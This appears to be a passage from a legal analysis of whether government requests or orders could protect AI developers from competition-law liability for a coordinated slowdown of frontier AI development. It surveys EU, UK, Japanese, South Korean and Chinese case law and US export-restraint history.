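3. If the law only facilitated or encouraged the conduct, the authority may penalise the firms for the past as well, but it must take the legal background into account when it sets the fine.

The Court left the Italian judges to decide how much freedom the manufacturers had kept. It pointed out that firms compete on more than price, so a ministry that fixes the price does not necessarily exclude all competition. A similar argument would arise over an AI pause. A statute that halted training runs above a certain size would leave developers free to compete on price, the quality of existing models and customer service, so they would be responsible for any agreement they made on those.

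The *CIF* ruling also limits what a member state could achieve by ordering a slowdown itself. If a state passed a law obliging developers to agree on launch dates, any competition authority in the Union would have to disregard the law. The developers would be safe from fines only until an authority's decision against the law became final. The state would risk breaching its duty under the treaties not to require or favour agreements that Article 101 forbids.

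### Pressure without a law

Ministers often get what they want by putting pressure on companies, without legislation. The leading case on such pressure is *Asia Motor France* (T-387/94, 1996). Companies that imported several smaller Japanese car makes into France complained that the official importers of Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Mazda and Mitsubishi had an understanding with the French administration, under which the five would keep their combined share to about 3% of the French market and the administration would keep other Japanese makes out.

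The Commission twice rejected the complaint because, in its view, the importers had no freedom of action. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions) annulled both rejections. In its 1996 judgment, the court accepted that government pressure could excuse a firm even if no legal rule required the conduct. But the authorities must have imposed the conduct unilaterally through irresistible pressure, such as a threat of state measures likely to cause the firm substantial losses. The evidence of this must be objective, relevant and consistent, and the documents the Commission relied on did not meet that standard.

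The burden of proof was unusual here because the regulator argued that the firms had been compelled and the complainants denied it. The same standard of proof applies when firms raise the defence themselves, and a developer pressured by telephone would find it hard to meet. The developer would need records from the time showing who made the threat, what measure the official had in mind and what losses it would have caused. Statements drafted after the Commission opened its investigation would probably fail the test of consistency if earlier emails discussed the commercial benefits of the arrangement.

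The word "unilaterally" also matters. The French importers had apparently obtained protection from other Japanese brands in return for limiting their own sales, which looks more like a bargain than an imposition. An AI company that helped a ministry design a slowdown, or received subsidies or faster permits for joining it, would have the same difficulty showing that the slowdown was imposed on it.

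In the Greek ferries case, shipping companies on the routes between Greece and Italy blamed the Greek ministry responsible for shipping. The ministry regulated domestic fares and had urged the companies to keep increases on the international routes within the rate of inflation and to avoid a price war. In 2003 the Court of First Instance found that none of this had prevented each line from setting its own fares. A company can follow a minister's request to "keep prices moderate" or "not race" without coordinating with its competitors.

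### The French beef agreement

The nearest EU parallel to a pacing agreement convened by a minister in a crisis is the October 2001 agreement between French cattle farmers and slaughterers. Beef consumption had collapsed after new cases of mad cow disease, and farmers facing falling cattle prices had begun to blockade slaughterhouses. The agriculture minister pressed the two sides to negotiate and strongly supported a deal. On 24 October, four farmers' federations and two slaughterers' federations signed a scale of minimum prices for cows past their breeding or milking life. They also agreed to suspend beef imports temporarily.

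On 26 November the Commission warned the federations that the agreement appeared to break competition law. They replied that it would end as planned at the close of the month. But they continued it orally, and the Commission found that the infringement lasted until 11 January 2002. In April 2003 it fined the six federations €16.68 million, including €12 million for FNSEA, the main farmers' union.

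The federations argued that the minister had wanted the agreement. The Court of First Instance accepted in December 2006 that he had encouraged it, but held that Article 101 applies even where national authorities have known of, authorised or encouraged the conduct. There was no evidence that he had forced anyone to sign. The Court of Justice dismissed the remaining appeals in 2008.

The fines nevertheless fell steeply. The Commission had counted the minister's intervention in favour of the deal as a mitigating circumstance for the slaughterers' side. It then cut every federation's fine by 60% because of the exceptional state of the industry. The judges found this insufficient and raised the cut to 70%, which reduced FNSEA's fine to €9 million and the total to about €12.7 million. One slaughterers' federation had challenged the decision too late, so it did not receive the larger cut.

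The judges granted the 70% reduction in response to a crisis in which consumption had fallen and prices had not recovered despite public support. They also took into account the novelty of fining farmers' unions, and the parties fined were non-profit federations. The figure should therefore not be treated as the usual discount for following a minister's request. A handful of AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could point to an emergency, but hardly to a collapse in demand for their products. They would cite a danger to the public, whereas the beef farmers were trying to save their own incomes. A judge might find the companies' motive more sympathetic but still see less financial reason for leniency.

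A firm can also quickly lose the benefit of official support through its own conduct. After the warning, the federations secretly continued the agreement that the Commission had questioned. This led to a higher fine and was hard to reconcile with their claim that they had simply done as the minister asked.

### Orders from outside the Union

All of these pressures came from a member state, which the Commission can sue and whose laws it can have set aside. A request from the American or Chinese government is different because EU institutions cannot disapply those countries' statutes.

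In its *Aluminium* decision of December 1984, the Commission considered the involvement of foreign governments. From 1963 to 1976, Western producers bought up the aluminium that the Soviet bloc offered for sale in the West, mostly through a London metal merchant, so that it would not undercut them. The sellers, which were state trading organisations, claimed immunity as arms of their governments, but the Commission treated them as ordinary businesses because they were selling metal. The producers pointed out that the British government had known of and favoured the scheme. The Commission did not accept this as an excuse, although it imposed no fines on arrangements that had ended years before.

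In the same decision the Commission considered whether to hold back out of respect for other countries. It observed that it was not asking any firm to break its own country's law, and added that a foreign state's interest would have to outweigh the Community's fundamental interest in undistorted competition. That would be difficult to show, but the Commission recognised that a direct conflict with foreign law might be different.

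The Court of Justice came closest to the question of foreign compulsion in *Wood Pulp* (1988). It found no conflict between US and Community law because the American producers' exemption permitted export cartels but did not require them. The Court did not decide whether international law contains a rule against interfering with another state's policies, because the conditions for applying one were not met. It also noted that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them. A developer that joined a pact under an American exemption would be in the same position as the pulp producers, and its case would be weaker still if the White House did not object.

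Airlines in the air freight cartel had a stronger case for blaming foreign regulators. Between December 1999 and February 2006, they coordinated fuel and security surcharges and their refusal to pay commission on them. Several argued that authorities outside Europe had required the coordination. In Hong Kong, for example, the civil aviation department had to approve fuel surcharges, and an association of carriers applied on its members' behalf. The Commission accepted that some foreign rules had encouraged airlines to coordinate, but not that the rules explained the cartel. Local filing procedures could hardly account for worldwide contacts about surcharges.

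The case took 20 years. The Commission first imposed fines of about €790 million in 2010. The General Court annulled that decision in 2015, and the Commission then re-adopted most of it (Monckton Chambers, *Court of Justice of the EU brings down the final curtain*, 2026). In 2017 the Commission fined 19 airlines a total of €776 million (Macfarlanes, *Final boarding call*). In 2022 the General Court reduced the fines of Air Canada, Japan Airlines, British Airways, Cathay Pacific and LATAM.

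On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals of 12 airlines and cut only the fine on SAS Cargo, according to its press release *Airfreight cartel* (2026). FlightGlobal reports that the SAS fine fell from €70 million to about €63 million because of errors in the General Court's calculations. The Court also confirmed that the Commission could penalise the cartel over freight flown into the EU from other countries. This defeats any argument by AI developers that a service originating abroad is a matter only for the authorities there.

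No EU court is known to have cleared a company of a competition infringement because a non-EU state ordered its conduct, but the Court of Justice has not ruled out such an order as a full defence. The defence failed in past cases because the foreign state had not required the conduct.

The reasoning in *Ladbroke* supports extending the defence to compulsion by foreign states. The Court held that Article 101 covers only conduct that a firm chose, and a Chinese developer facing closure if it disobeys has no more choice than a French betting operator bound by French law. Since the rule rests on the firm's lack of freedom, it should not matter which state removed that freedom. The Commission's remarks in *Aluminium* and the Court's in *Wood Pulp* would also have been unnecessary if foreign requirements could make no difference.

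There are two serious objections to extending the defence to foreign orders. The first is that, if it covered them without limit, any government could exempt its exporters from Article 101 by passing a decree. A member state that orders a cartel breaks EU law itself, so the Commission can still act against the government when the firms are excused, and the *CIF* ruling limits the excuse to past conduct. Neither safeguard exists for a foreign order. The second objection is that a foreign firm can usually obey its own state without breaking EU law, either by no longer selling in Europe or by leaving European customers out of the restriction.

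A court could meet both objections by accepting the defence only where the foreign order covered conduct in the foreign state's own territory and the firm could not have exempted its European business. That would bring EU law close to the American agencies' position. The defence would probably protect a Chinese company that Beijing ordered to stop training a model in China. It would be less likely to protect the same company if Beijing ordered it to withhold a finished model from Europeans, because Beijing would be regulating the European market. A careful adviser would treat the defence as arguable where the order is foreign, but would still plan for a fine.

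### How encouragement lowers a fine

Under point 29 of its 2006 Guidelines on setting fines, the Commission may reduce a fine where public authorities or legislation have authorised or encouraged the conduct. A footnote adds that the Commission may still take action against the member state concerned. Point 29 is not limited to European authorities, and the Commission has applied it to foreign ones. The guidelines do not specify a percentage for the reduction.

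The Commission applies the reduction fairly late in calculating the fine. It starts with up to 30% of the firm's relevant annual sales in the European Economic Area and multiplies that by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels, it adds an entry charge of 15% to 25% of one year's relevant sales. It then adjusts the result for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, may increase it to deter very large companies, and finally caps the fine at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover for the previous year.

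Suppose a developer has relevant sales of €1 billion, the Commission uses 16% for both the yearly proportion and the entry charge, and the agreement lasts two years. The basic amount is €480 million. A 15% reduction for official encouragement would lower the fine by €72 million, to €408 million. If the ceiling on the fine were below €408 million, the reduction would make no difference.

In the air freight case, the Commission reduced every airline's fine by 15% because parts of the regulatory environment had encouraged price coordination. The reductions it has given in other sectors vary fairly widely.

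| Case | What the public authority did | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, 2003 | National regulator set limits on charges | 10% |
| Greek ferries, 1998 | Ministry regulated domestic fares by consultation and urged moderation abroad | 15% |
| Air freight, 2010 and 2017 | Foreign regulators approved surcharges and in places dealt with carriers jointly | 15% |
| Spanish raw tobacco, 2004 | Legal framework promoted collective negotiation between growers and processors | 40% for processors; token fines for growers |

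The larger reduction went to firms that could reasonably have misunderstood what the law allowed. Spanish rules had promoted bargaining between the two sides of the tobacco trade, and it was unclear where lawful negotiation ended. The airlines faced foreign rules that affected only some routes and countries. There are few such decisions, and the Commission has wide discretion in each, but they suggest that a developer should obtain an official request naming the parties, subject and duration of the arrangement. Such a request would support a larger reduction than a speech in favour of caution.

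The reduction applies only to the fine. Customers can still sue for damages in national courts, and a judge has no reason to reduce their compensation because a minister favoured the agreement. In *AI & Antitrust*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Hua and Belfield (2021) warn that such claims can be many times larger than the original penalty. In their example, the Commission found that Mastercard's card fees broke competition law but did not fine the company, and a British claimant then sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. The parties later settled for £200 million.

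### The Commission's statements on pacing AI

Three statements in one week of September 2026 showed how far the Commission has gone towards encouraging a slowdown. They followed a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on developers to "pace the frontier" and asked Washington to mediate or narrowly permit safety talks between competitors. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essay does not mention Europe.

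On 14 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to choose between speeding up and slowing down. He told reporters that the EU favoured innovation that complied with its rules, and that companies had to prove their services were safe. He said he was not aware of any approach from Anthropic about pacing. Accounts differ on what he said next. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a Cypriot report in Greek, reports that he added that the Commission would not enter into such bilateral discussions anyway. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist reports only that he would not comment on possible bilateral contacts.

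Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took a warmer line in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She reported that chief executives had called for a slowdown in self-improving models, and told members, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She named no companies, and Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she gave no date for the meeting. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes the intended guests as leading American laboratories.

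Perlman (2026) reported for Law360 that on 17 September Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official, Perlman reported, wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Neither position amounts to clearance for a pacing agreement.

Von der Leyen's speech encourages efforts that the industry had already begun, and it contains no instruction or penalty. A developer therefore could not plead it as compulsion under *Asia Motor France*. The speech might well help under point 29, because the Commission could hardly deny that its own president is a public authority. But she supported efforts to pace development only in general terms, and did not endorse any limit on training runs or any common release date. A developer would have a better argument if it could show that officials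 at the promised meeting had discussed the actual terms and raised no objection.

Some companies may hope to rely on the speech as an assurance that the Commission will not pursue them. EU courts protect such expectations only if an authorised source has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. A sentence in a parliamentary speech falls far short of this standard, and Regnier's briefing two days earlier would undermine any claim that the assurances were consistent. The Commission can issue more formal guidance, but it had not done so here.

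European law already contains some real commands for AI developers, but each applies to a single provider. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 93 the Commission may also "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Such a request is much closer to a command than anything in von der Leyen's speech. But two developers that agreed to delay their models together could not claim that Article 55 had left them no choice.

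Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, has published an Article 101 analysis of Amodei's proposal. He sees a possible infringement if coordination restricts innovation or puts new entrants at a disadvantage. He distinguishes this from genuine cooperation on safety, and thinks carefully structured talks on common standards may be lawful if they do not hinder anyone from entering the market or expanding. That condition would be hard for a pacing agreement to meet. If today's leading developers agreed on a ceiling for computing power, a rival about to overtake them would have to accept it or face whatever pressure the others could apply, and the existing leaders would keep their lead.

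Hua and Belfield reached a broadly similar view in 2021, before the AI Act and before anyone had proposed pacing in its present form. They examined 14 kinds of cooperation between companies and concluded that careful structuring could avoid serious problems under EU competition law. Most of the 14 were modest, such as exchanging information or setting standards. The closest to a pause was OpenAI's "Assist Clause", a promise that if another project came near to building advanced AI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. They acknowledged that carrying out this promise could mean effectively shutting down a business, but thought that extreme risks could justify the sacrifice. That is an argument for an exemption, however, and a firm that makes it accepts that it acted by choice.

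Huijts also finds that the AI Act generally does not cover models used only for internal research, or testing before a model reaches the market. The incidents that prompted the calls for a slowdown happened largely at that stage, and a pacing agreement would have to restrict work there. A developer that slowed its internal training together with its rivals therefore could not point to an EU rule that required it to slow down, let alone to coordinate with them.

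## Government direction as a defence in the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China

A developer that has settled its position under American and EU law may still face competition authorities in the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China. In each country it needs to know whether a legal requirement excuses an agreement, whether a foreign state's requirement counts, and how much weight informal official direction carries. Most of the decided cases concern informal direction. Courts and regulators in Japan and South Korea have dealt with several disputes in which firms blamed a ministry or regulator for what they had agreed.

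### United Kingdom

In the UK, Chapter I of the *Competition Act 1998* prohibits anticompetitive agreements and closely follows Article 101. Since January 2025 the prohibition has covered agreements made and carried out abroad if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. Paragraph 5 of Schedule 3 excludes an agreement from the prohibition to the extent that the firms made it "in order to comply with a legal requirement".

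Like the American and European defences, the exclusion covers only what the firms must agree in order to obey the requirement.

A legal requirement must come from an enactment in force in the United Kingdom or from the agreements that governed its departure from the EU. A binding direction that a regulator issues under a statutory power can qualify. A minister's request or an American or Chinese order cannot, because the definition is a closed list of sources. Until the end of 2020, the list also included the law of other EU member states, but only where that law had legal effect in the UK.

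A Chinese developer under orders from Beijing could still argue, relying on the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Ladbroke*, that it had made no choice and so fell outside the prohibition. British courts and the Competition and Markets Authority must generally follow EU case law from before 2021, but may depart from it for specified reasons. The authority would reply that Parliament has already decided whose requirements count. That seems the better reading, but there appears to be no decided British case in which a firm pleaded a foreign order.

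Schedule 3 also lets the government protect an agreement that no law requires. Under paragraph 7, the Secretary of State may by order exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition if satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power several times in 2020 and 2021, for cooperation between grocers during the pandemic, carbon dioxide supplies and the renewal of football broadcasting deals. The Secretary of State may limit an order to specified circumstances, and may provide that the prohibition is treated as never having applied. A minister could therefore protect developers that had already paused, and customers would have no claim for damages under Chapter I because there would be no infringement.

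Paragraph 6 gives the Secretary of State a similar power to avoid a conflict with one of the country's international obligations. The power would cover a treaty on frontier AI that Britain had joined. It would not cover a joint conclusion from the dialogue between the United States and China, because that would not bind Britain. The Secretary of State may designate a looser international arrangement on civil aviation as an obligation, but the Act provides no such power for AI.

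These powers weaken any argument based on informal encouragement. The government would hardly have needed to make an order about football if a telephone call from a minister could excuse an agreement. A developer that relied on such a call could ask for a smaller penalty on the ground that it was genuinely uncertain whether it was breaking the law, but it would have to explain why it had not asked for an order.

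### Japan

Japanese ministries have long steered companies through administrative guidance, meaning requests, recommendations and advice that fall short of a formal order. The leading case is the criminal prosecution of oil companies and their sales executives for five joint price increases in 1973. Crude oil prices had risen sharply since late 1970, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to limit how much of the increase companies passed on to consumers.

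MITI began in February 1971 by telling the head of the Petroleum Association, the industry's trade body, that companies must not raise prices without first notifying the ministry. That spring the ministry required companies to absorb ten cents of the increase on each barrel and gave them figures for each type of fuel. From 1972 officials let the industry draft its own proposals, which they approved, rejected or sent back. In June 1973 they approved an increase for July, then asked the industry to postpone it for a month, partly because parliament was sitting.

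On 24 February 1984, the Supreme Court of Japan accepted that a company could hardly have ignored MITI and raised prices on its own, so it would have been unreasonable to forbid all discussion of prices among the companies. They could lawfully pool their data and agree on the largest increase to request, as long as each remained free to decide whether to raise its prices and by how much. But the executives had also agreed that everyone would raise prices to the approved limit from a set date, and soon after each meeting the companies sent their branches broadly matching instructions.

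The Court also explained when guidance can excuse an agreement that would otherwise be illegal. A ministry may guide prices without an express statutory power if the circumstances call for it, its methods are socially acceptable, and the guidance does not conflict in substance with the Antimonopoly Act's ultimate aims of protecting consumers and promoting the sound development of the economy. Firms that follow and cooperate with such guidance do not act unlawfully. MITI's guidance met the test, but the executives had gone beyond it by turning a price ceiling into a common price.

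This is more generous than the EU rule, under which encouragement can only reduce a fine. AI developers would find the last condition hardest to satisfy, because MITI was holding prices down for consumers, whereas a ministry that asked for a pause would be delaying products that consumers want. The developers would have to persuade a court that the public gained more from the reduction in risk than it lost from the delay.

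The Court acquitted one company and its executive, although he had been present when the others agreed on all five price increases, the last time by telephone. The company had a market share of about 1.4%, sold most of its fuel to four trading houses at negotiated prices, and raised prices by different amounts and on different dates from its rivals. The Court held that the executive's presence did not prove he had joined the price agreements, since he might have come only to help prepare the industry's request to MITI. A developer that attends a ministry's meeting on pacing would benefit from similar evidence that it made its own decisions about training and release.

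A second prosecution, over limits on oil refining, is closer to a pacing agreement because it concerned output. According to the judgment, which the Courts of Japan have published, MITI's involvement in production limits went back to 1962. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court acquitted the Petroleum Association and two other defendants because they lacked criminal intent. The executives in the price-fixing case later relied on that acquittal, but the Supreme Court found that they had known their conduct was illegal. Lack of intent is a defence only to the criminal charge, because the Japan Fair Trade Commission does not have to prove criminal intent to order firms to end a cartel.

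The Petroleum Association also contested a separate case over a price increase it had decided on in February 1971. It argued that MITI's later guidance had superseded the decision and restored competition within the ministry's limits. The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeal because guidance does not end an existing agreement unless the association clearly abandons it. Developers that agreed on a pause first and got a ministry's support afterwards would have the same problem.

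### The Japanese guidelines on administrative guidance

In June 1994, the Japan Fair Trade Commission issued guidelines on administrative guidance under the Antimonopoly Act. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *国保連合会介護給付適正化システムの改修における福祉用具の介護給付の適正化の推進について* (2009), a notice about the cost of care equipment, reproduces them. The e-Gov Data Portal's entry for the guidelines, *行政指導に関する独占禁止法上の考え方* (2014), was last modified in April 2024, so a lawyer should check the current text.

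Under the guidelines, firms may follow guidance that has a specific basis in statute if each decides independently to follow it. If the guidance leads them to form a cartel, the Antimonopoly Act still applies unless a law exempts it. The firms bear direct legal responsibility even though the ministry prompted them.

The Commission considers guidance most likely to produce a cartel when a ministry gives it through a trade association, because companies often agree to specific demands only if their rivals do the same. Guidance to an industry's leading firms, or a uniform standard for many firms, can have a similar effect. Officials also risk creating a cartel when they set output targets, have rivals exchange views on supply plans, or tell firms to take turns investing in new equipment. To prepare a forecast, a ministry may ask each company separately for its plans. An AI ministry could therefore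 ask each developer when it expects to train its next models.

The Commission treats guidance on safety and quality standards more leniently. It generally accepts a ministry encouraging an industry to adopt such standards, provided the industry does not use them to harm customers unduly or force its members to comply. A common method of testing models for dangerous abilities would probably be acceptable. A ceiling on training runs would look more like a limit on output, and enforcing it against a reluctant developer would increase the antitrust risk.

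Courts have also considered safety as a justification when no ministry was involved. In a case the Tokyo District Court decided in 1997, an association of toy gun makers had adopted voluntary limits on firing power and pressed wholesalers not to stock a rival's more powerful model. The court accepted that safety could be a legitimate aim, but held the association liable because its own members were not keeping to the limits. If AI developers agreed to a pause and asked cloud providers to refuse a rival that would not join, they could expect a judge to look closely at whether they were keeping to the pause themselves.

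The toy gun argument drew on another part of the 1984 judgment. The Antimonopoly Act prohibits restraints that are "contrary to the public interest", and the Supreme Court held that this normally means contrary to free competition, but that in exceptional cases a judge may weigh competition against the interest the agreement protects. Preventing a catastrophe is a strong candidate for such an exception, though the oil companies' argument on this point failed.

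Japanese competition law can apply to conduct outside Japan. In *2016 (Gyo-Hi) 233*, the Supreme Court of Japan applied the Antimonopoly Act's financial penalties to a cartel that had agreed the prices of television tubes outside the country. The tubes were sold to overseas subsidiaries of Japanese companies, and the firms penalised included Samsung SDI in Malaysia, according to Mondaq's *Japan's Supreme Court rules that competition law can apply to price fixing*.

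There appears to be no Japanese decision on conduct ordered by a foreign government. The 1984 test would be hard to apply to such conduct, because the Court relied on MITI's duties under Japanese statutes, which a foreign ministry does not have. A developer could instead argue that it had been forced to act. Mondaq reports that, in a case about bids by NEC and Toshiba, the Commission considered whether officials had forced the companies to act as they did and found that they had not. Those officials were Japanese, but the finding suggests that force might have made a difference.

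The Commission has begun to advise on cooperation that supports government policy. In November 2025 it published its views on 15 sample cases of joint projects for economic security, including information exchanges and joint procurement, according to MLex's *Japan publishes antitrust guideline for joint projects on economic security* (2025).

### South Korea

Article 116 of South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act exempts a company's justifiable acts under another statute, or under an order issued under one. Korean courts read this exemption narrowly. The other law must specifically allow an exception to free competition, and the company may do no more than is necessary to comply with that law.

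South Korea's Supreme Court took a similar approach to the Marine Transportation Act, which allows shipping lines to make certain joint arrangements. The Seoul High Court had ruled that the Korea Fair Trade Commission had no authority over such conduct. The Supreme Court reversed because the Act did not say who should deal with arrangements that seriously restricted competition, or how. It held that the Commission could act at least against arrangements that the lines had not reported under the Act, according to Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*. A Korean AI law that merely encouraged developers to cooperate on safety would therefore be unlikely to displace competition law.

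Of the four countries, South Korea has the clearest judicial guidance on foreign orders. In 2014 its Supreme Court considered fuel surcharges on air cargo flown from Japan. The airlines relied on Japanese aviation law in their defence, but the Court held that foreign permission alone does not exclude Korean law. A court may decline to apply Korean law, however, if a firm cannot obey both countries' laws and the need to respect the foreign law clearly outweighs the need to regulate. It must consider the effect on the Korean market, how far the foreign government was involved, and how much applying Korean law would harm the firm and that government's legitimate interests.

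The airlines lost because they could have acted differently without breaking Japanese law. A Chinese developer's defence could get further if Beijing had ordered it to join its rivals in halting training, but it would still have to satisfy a balancing test that resembles American comity more than the compulsion defence. The defence would fail at the start for a US company that had joined a voluntary pact at the White House.

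A regulator's support may do little to protect companies from an antitrust case. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission accused SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus of coordinating the incentives they paid retailers so that none of them gained or lost too many customers. The telecoms regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, replied that the coordination resulted from its administrative guidance. *Companies cry foul over gov’t’s flip-flopping stance* (The Korea Times, 2024) reported that the companies faced a possible total fine of 5.5 trillion won (about $4 billion).

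The companies argued that they had followed binding rules on handset sales. According to Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Cartels 2025*, the regulator defended them throughout. It pointed out that it had already punished them for breaking its rules, so they had no incentive to collude. This was strong support because the regulator could plausibly punish them again.

The Fair Trade Commission nevertheless decided in March 2025 that the three companies had broken the law for about seven years from November 2015. It did not deny that the regulator had issued guidance, but found that the companies had agreed on matters beyond it, as Asia Business Daily's *[Q&A] Fair Trade Commission* reports. The regulator's rules covered incentives, while the companies had managed the flow of customers between them. The companies said they had only complied with the regulator's enforcement of telecoms law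 and would consider legal action, according to Asia Business Daily.

The Commission announced a fine of 114 billion won, about 2% of the sum reported five months earlier. Jeon and colleagues put the mobile carriers' total at 96.3 billion won. The Commission's rules allow a lower fine where government policy prompted the conduct, but the published accounts do not show how much of the drop from the earlier reported sum, if any, was due to the regulator's role.

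AI developers could easily repeat the companies' mistake. Suppose a Korean ministry asked each of them to limit the computing power used for training. If they then divided the permitted total among themselves, or promised not to recruit each other's customers during the slowdown, they would be agreeing on matters the request did not cover. Even if ministry officials gave evidence for them, the competition authority might not be convinced.

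### China

The Chinese government argued in the vitamin C litigation that its exporters had no choice, but its own competition law gives only limited relief to firms that officials force into anticompetitive conduct. Article 44 of the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids officials to abuse their power in this way. Under rules that the State Administration for Market Regulation issued in 2023, a firm that proves officials forced it into an agreement may receive a lighter penalty, but the rules do not treat such force as a complete defence.

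In 2015 the Chinese authorities announced that the telecoms regulator in Yunnan province had organised an agreement among the local branches of four operators to limit the gifts they offered subscribers. The provincial competition authority fined the operators about 13 million yuan. No government has yet organised such an agreement among AI developers.

Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts agreements that serve any of several purposes, and those covered by other laws or by rules of the State Council, the country's cabinet. If the Council formally required developers to coordinate a pause, they would have a strong claim to exemption. An instruction from a ministry or province without backing from a law or State Council rule could count as an abuse of power, and the firms could then seek only a reduced fine.

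Article 2 of China's antitrust law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, so it would apply to a pacing agreement made in Washington that had this effect. In 2014 Chinese authorities fined ten Japanese makers of car parts and bearings about 1.24 billion yuan, and the bearing makers had held some of their price meetings in Japan. The effect of a pacing agreement could be harder to show. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a Chinese regulator might have to point to customers who use American models through other products. A slowdown in the United States might even help Chinese developers.

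If the regulator established an effect, it would have little difficulty classifying the agreement as prohibited, because Article 17 expressly bars competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology and new products. The companies would then have to seek an exemption under Article 20, which covers agreements that serve the public interest, for example by saving energy, protecting the environment or relieving disasters. They would have to prove that the agreement did not severely restrict competition and that consumers shared the benefit.

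Safety from dangerous AI could plausibly count as a public interest, since the listed examples are not exhaustive. A request from Washington would not strengthen that argument, because the law gives no special status to foreign orders. The request could also hurt the companies politically, since Beijing has reportedly rejected a slowdown and would be judging a restraint promoted by its main rival. Another exemption protects legitimate interests in foreign trade and does not impose the extra conditions on competition and consumers, but it fits Chinese exporters much better than American developers.

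The companies' position would be worse if the agreement singled out Chinese customers. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets those harmed sue. If a developer withheld a model from Chinese users at Washington's request, the request could therefore support a claim against the developer instead of excusing it. The normal fine for the competition infringement itself is between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales.

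### The four forums compared

The table assumes that each country's competition law applies to the agreement.

| Forum | Does a legal requirement excuse the conduct? | Does a foreign state's requirement count? | What is informal direction worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if it comes from a UK enactment and the firms made the agreement in order to comply. Ministers can also exclude agreements by order. | Not under Schedule 3. A plea that the firm had no choice remains untested. | No immunity without an order; possibly a lower penalty. |
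| Japan | Yes, if a statute exempts the agreement. A statutory basis for guidance does not by itself permit a cartel. | Undecided. The 1984 test relies on a Japanese ministry's powers. | Lawful guidance can excuse an agreement that stays within it. It can also show a lack of criminal intent. |
| South Korea | Yes, if another law specifically allows the restriction and the firms do only what is necessary. | Possibly, if the firm had no lawful choice and respect for the foreign law clearly outweighs Korean interests. | No protection for anything agreed beyond the guidance; possibly a lower fine. |
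| China | Probably, if national law or a State Council rule provides for it. | The law has no special rule. The firms would need an ordinary exemption. | A lighter penalty if officials forced the agreement. |

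## Turning a government request into legal protection

A government that asks rival producers to hold back leaves them exposed to lawsuits unless it also gives them legal protection that a court will recognise. In 1968 the United States only asked foreign steel producers, and Congress later had to protect them by statute. The United States took more care with Japanese cars in 1981, and that arrangement is still the best model for a government that needs foreign firms to cooperate.

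### Steel exports, 1968 to 1974

In the late 1960s American steel companies were losing customers to imports, and members of Congress wanted quotas. The State Department preferred a voluntary restraint agreement, in which foreign producers promise to limit their exports at a government's request. In 1968 Japanese and European producers wrote to the Secretary of State, stating the most steel they would ship to the United States in each of the next three years. In 1972 they extended the promise through 1974, and British producers joined them. The producers said in their letters that they assumed the arrangement did not break American law.

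Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued the Secretary of State and the producers in 1972, arguing that the officials had exceeded their powers and that the producers had violated the Sherman Act. It dropped the antitrust claims before judgment, but in *Consumers Union v. Rogers* (1973) Judge Gerhard Gesell commented on them anyway. He held that the President could ask foreign companies for such promises but had no authority to exempt the arrangement from the antitrust laws.

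In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the President could seek the producers' promises to limit exports. It set aside Gesell's declaration on antitrust because the consumers had dropped those claims. The court therefore did not decide whether the producers could lawfully agree to the limits.

Congress closed the gap with section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, which became law on 3 January 1975. The section protected anyone who had negotiated or carried out a limit on steel exports to the United States from liability under federal antitrust law and similar state law. It applied only if they had acted at the Secretary of State's request before the Act became law and the limit ended by 1 January 1975.

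Section 607 made immunity depend on whether an official had requested the conduct, a test no court had been willing to adopt. But the producers had risked antitrust liability for six years before they received immunity, and it covered only one product and past conduct. It also had no effect on any other country's competition law. An AI developer that joined a pacing agreement today in the hope of similar immunity would be taking the risk that a future Congress might not grant it.

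### Japanese car exports, 1981

By 1981 American carmakers wanted protection from Japanese imports, and the Reagan administration wanted to avoid legislated quotas. On 1 May Japan's government announced that it would limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the year starting that April, down from about 1.82 million in 1980. American officials presented the limit as Japan's own decision.

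The Ministry of International Trade and Industry divided the total among the carmakers and sent each a written directive stating its maximum. If a company looked likely to exceed its share, the ministry could require licences for car exports and penalise companies that exported without one. Japan's ambassador described the plan in a letter to the US Attorney General, William French Smith. Smith replied on 7 May that the Justice Department regarded the carmakers' compliance as compelled by a government acting within its sovereign powers, and that American courts would probably agree.

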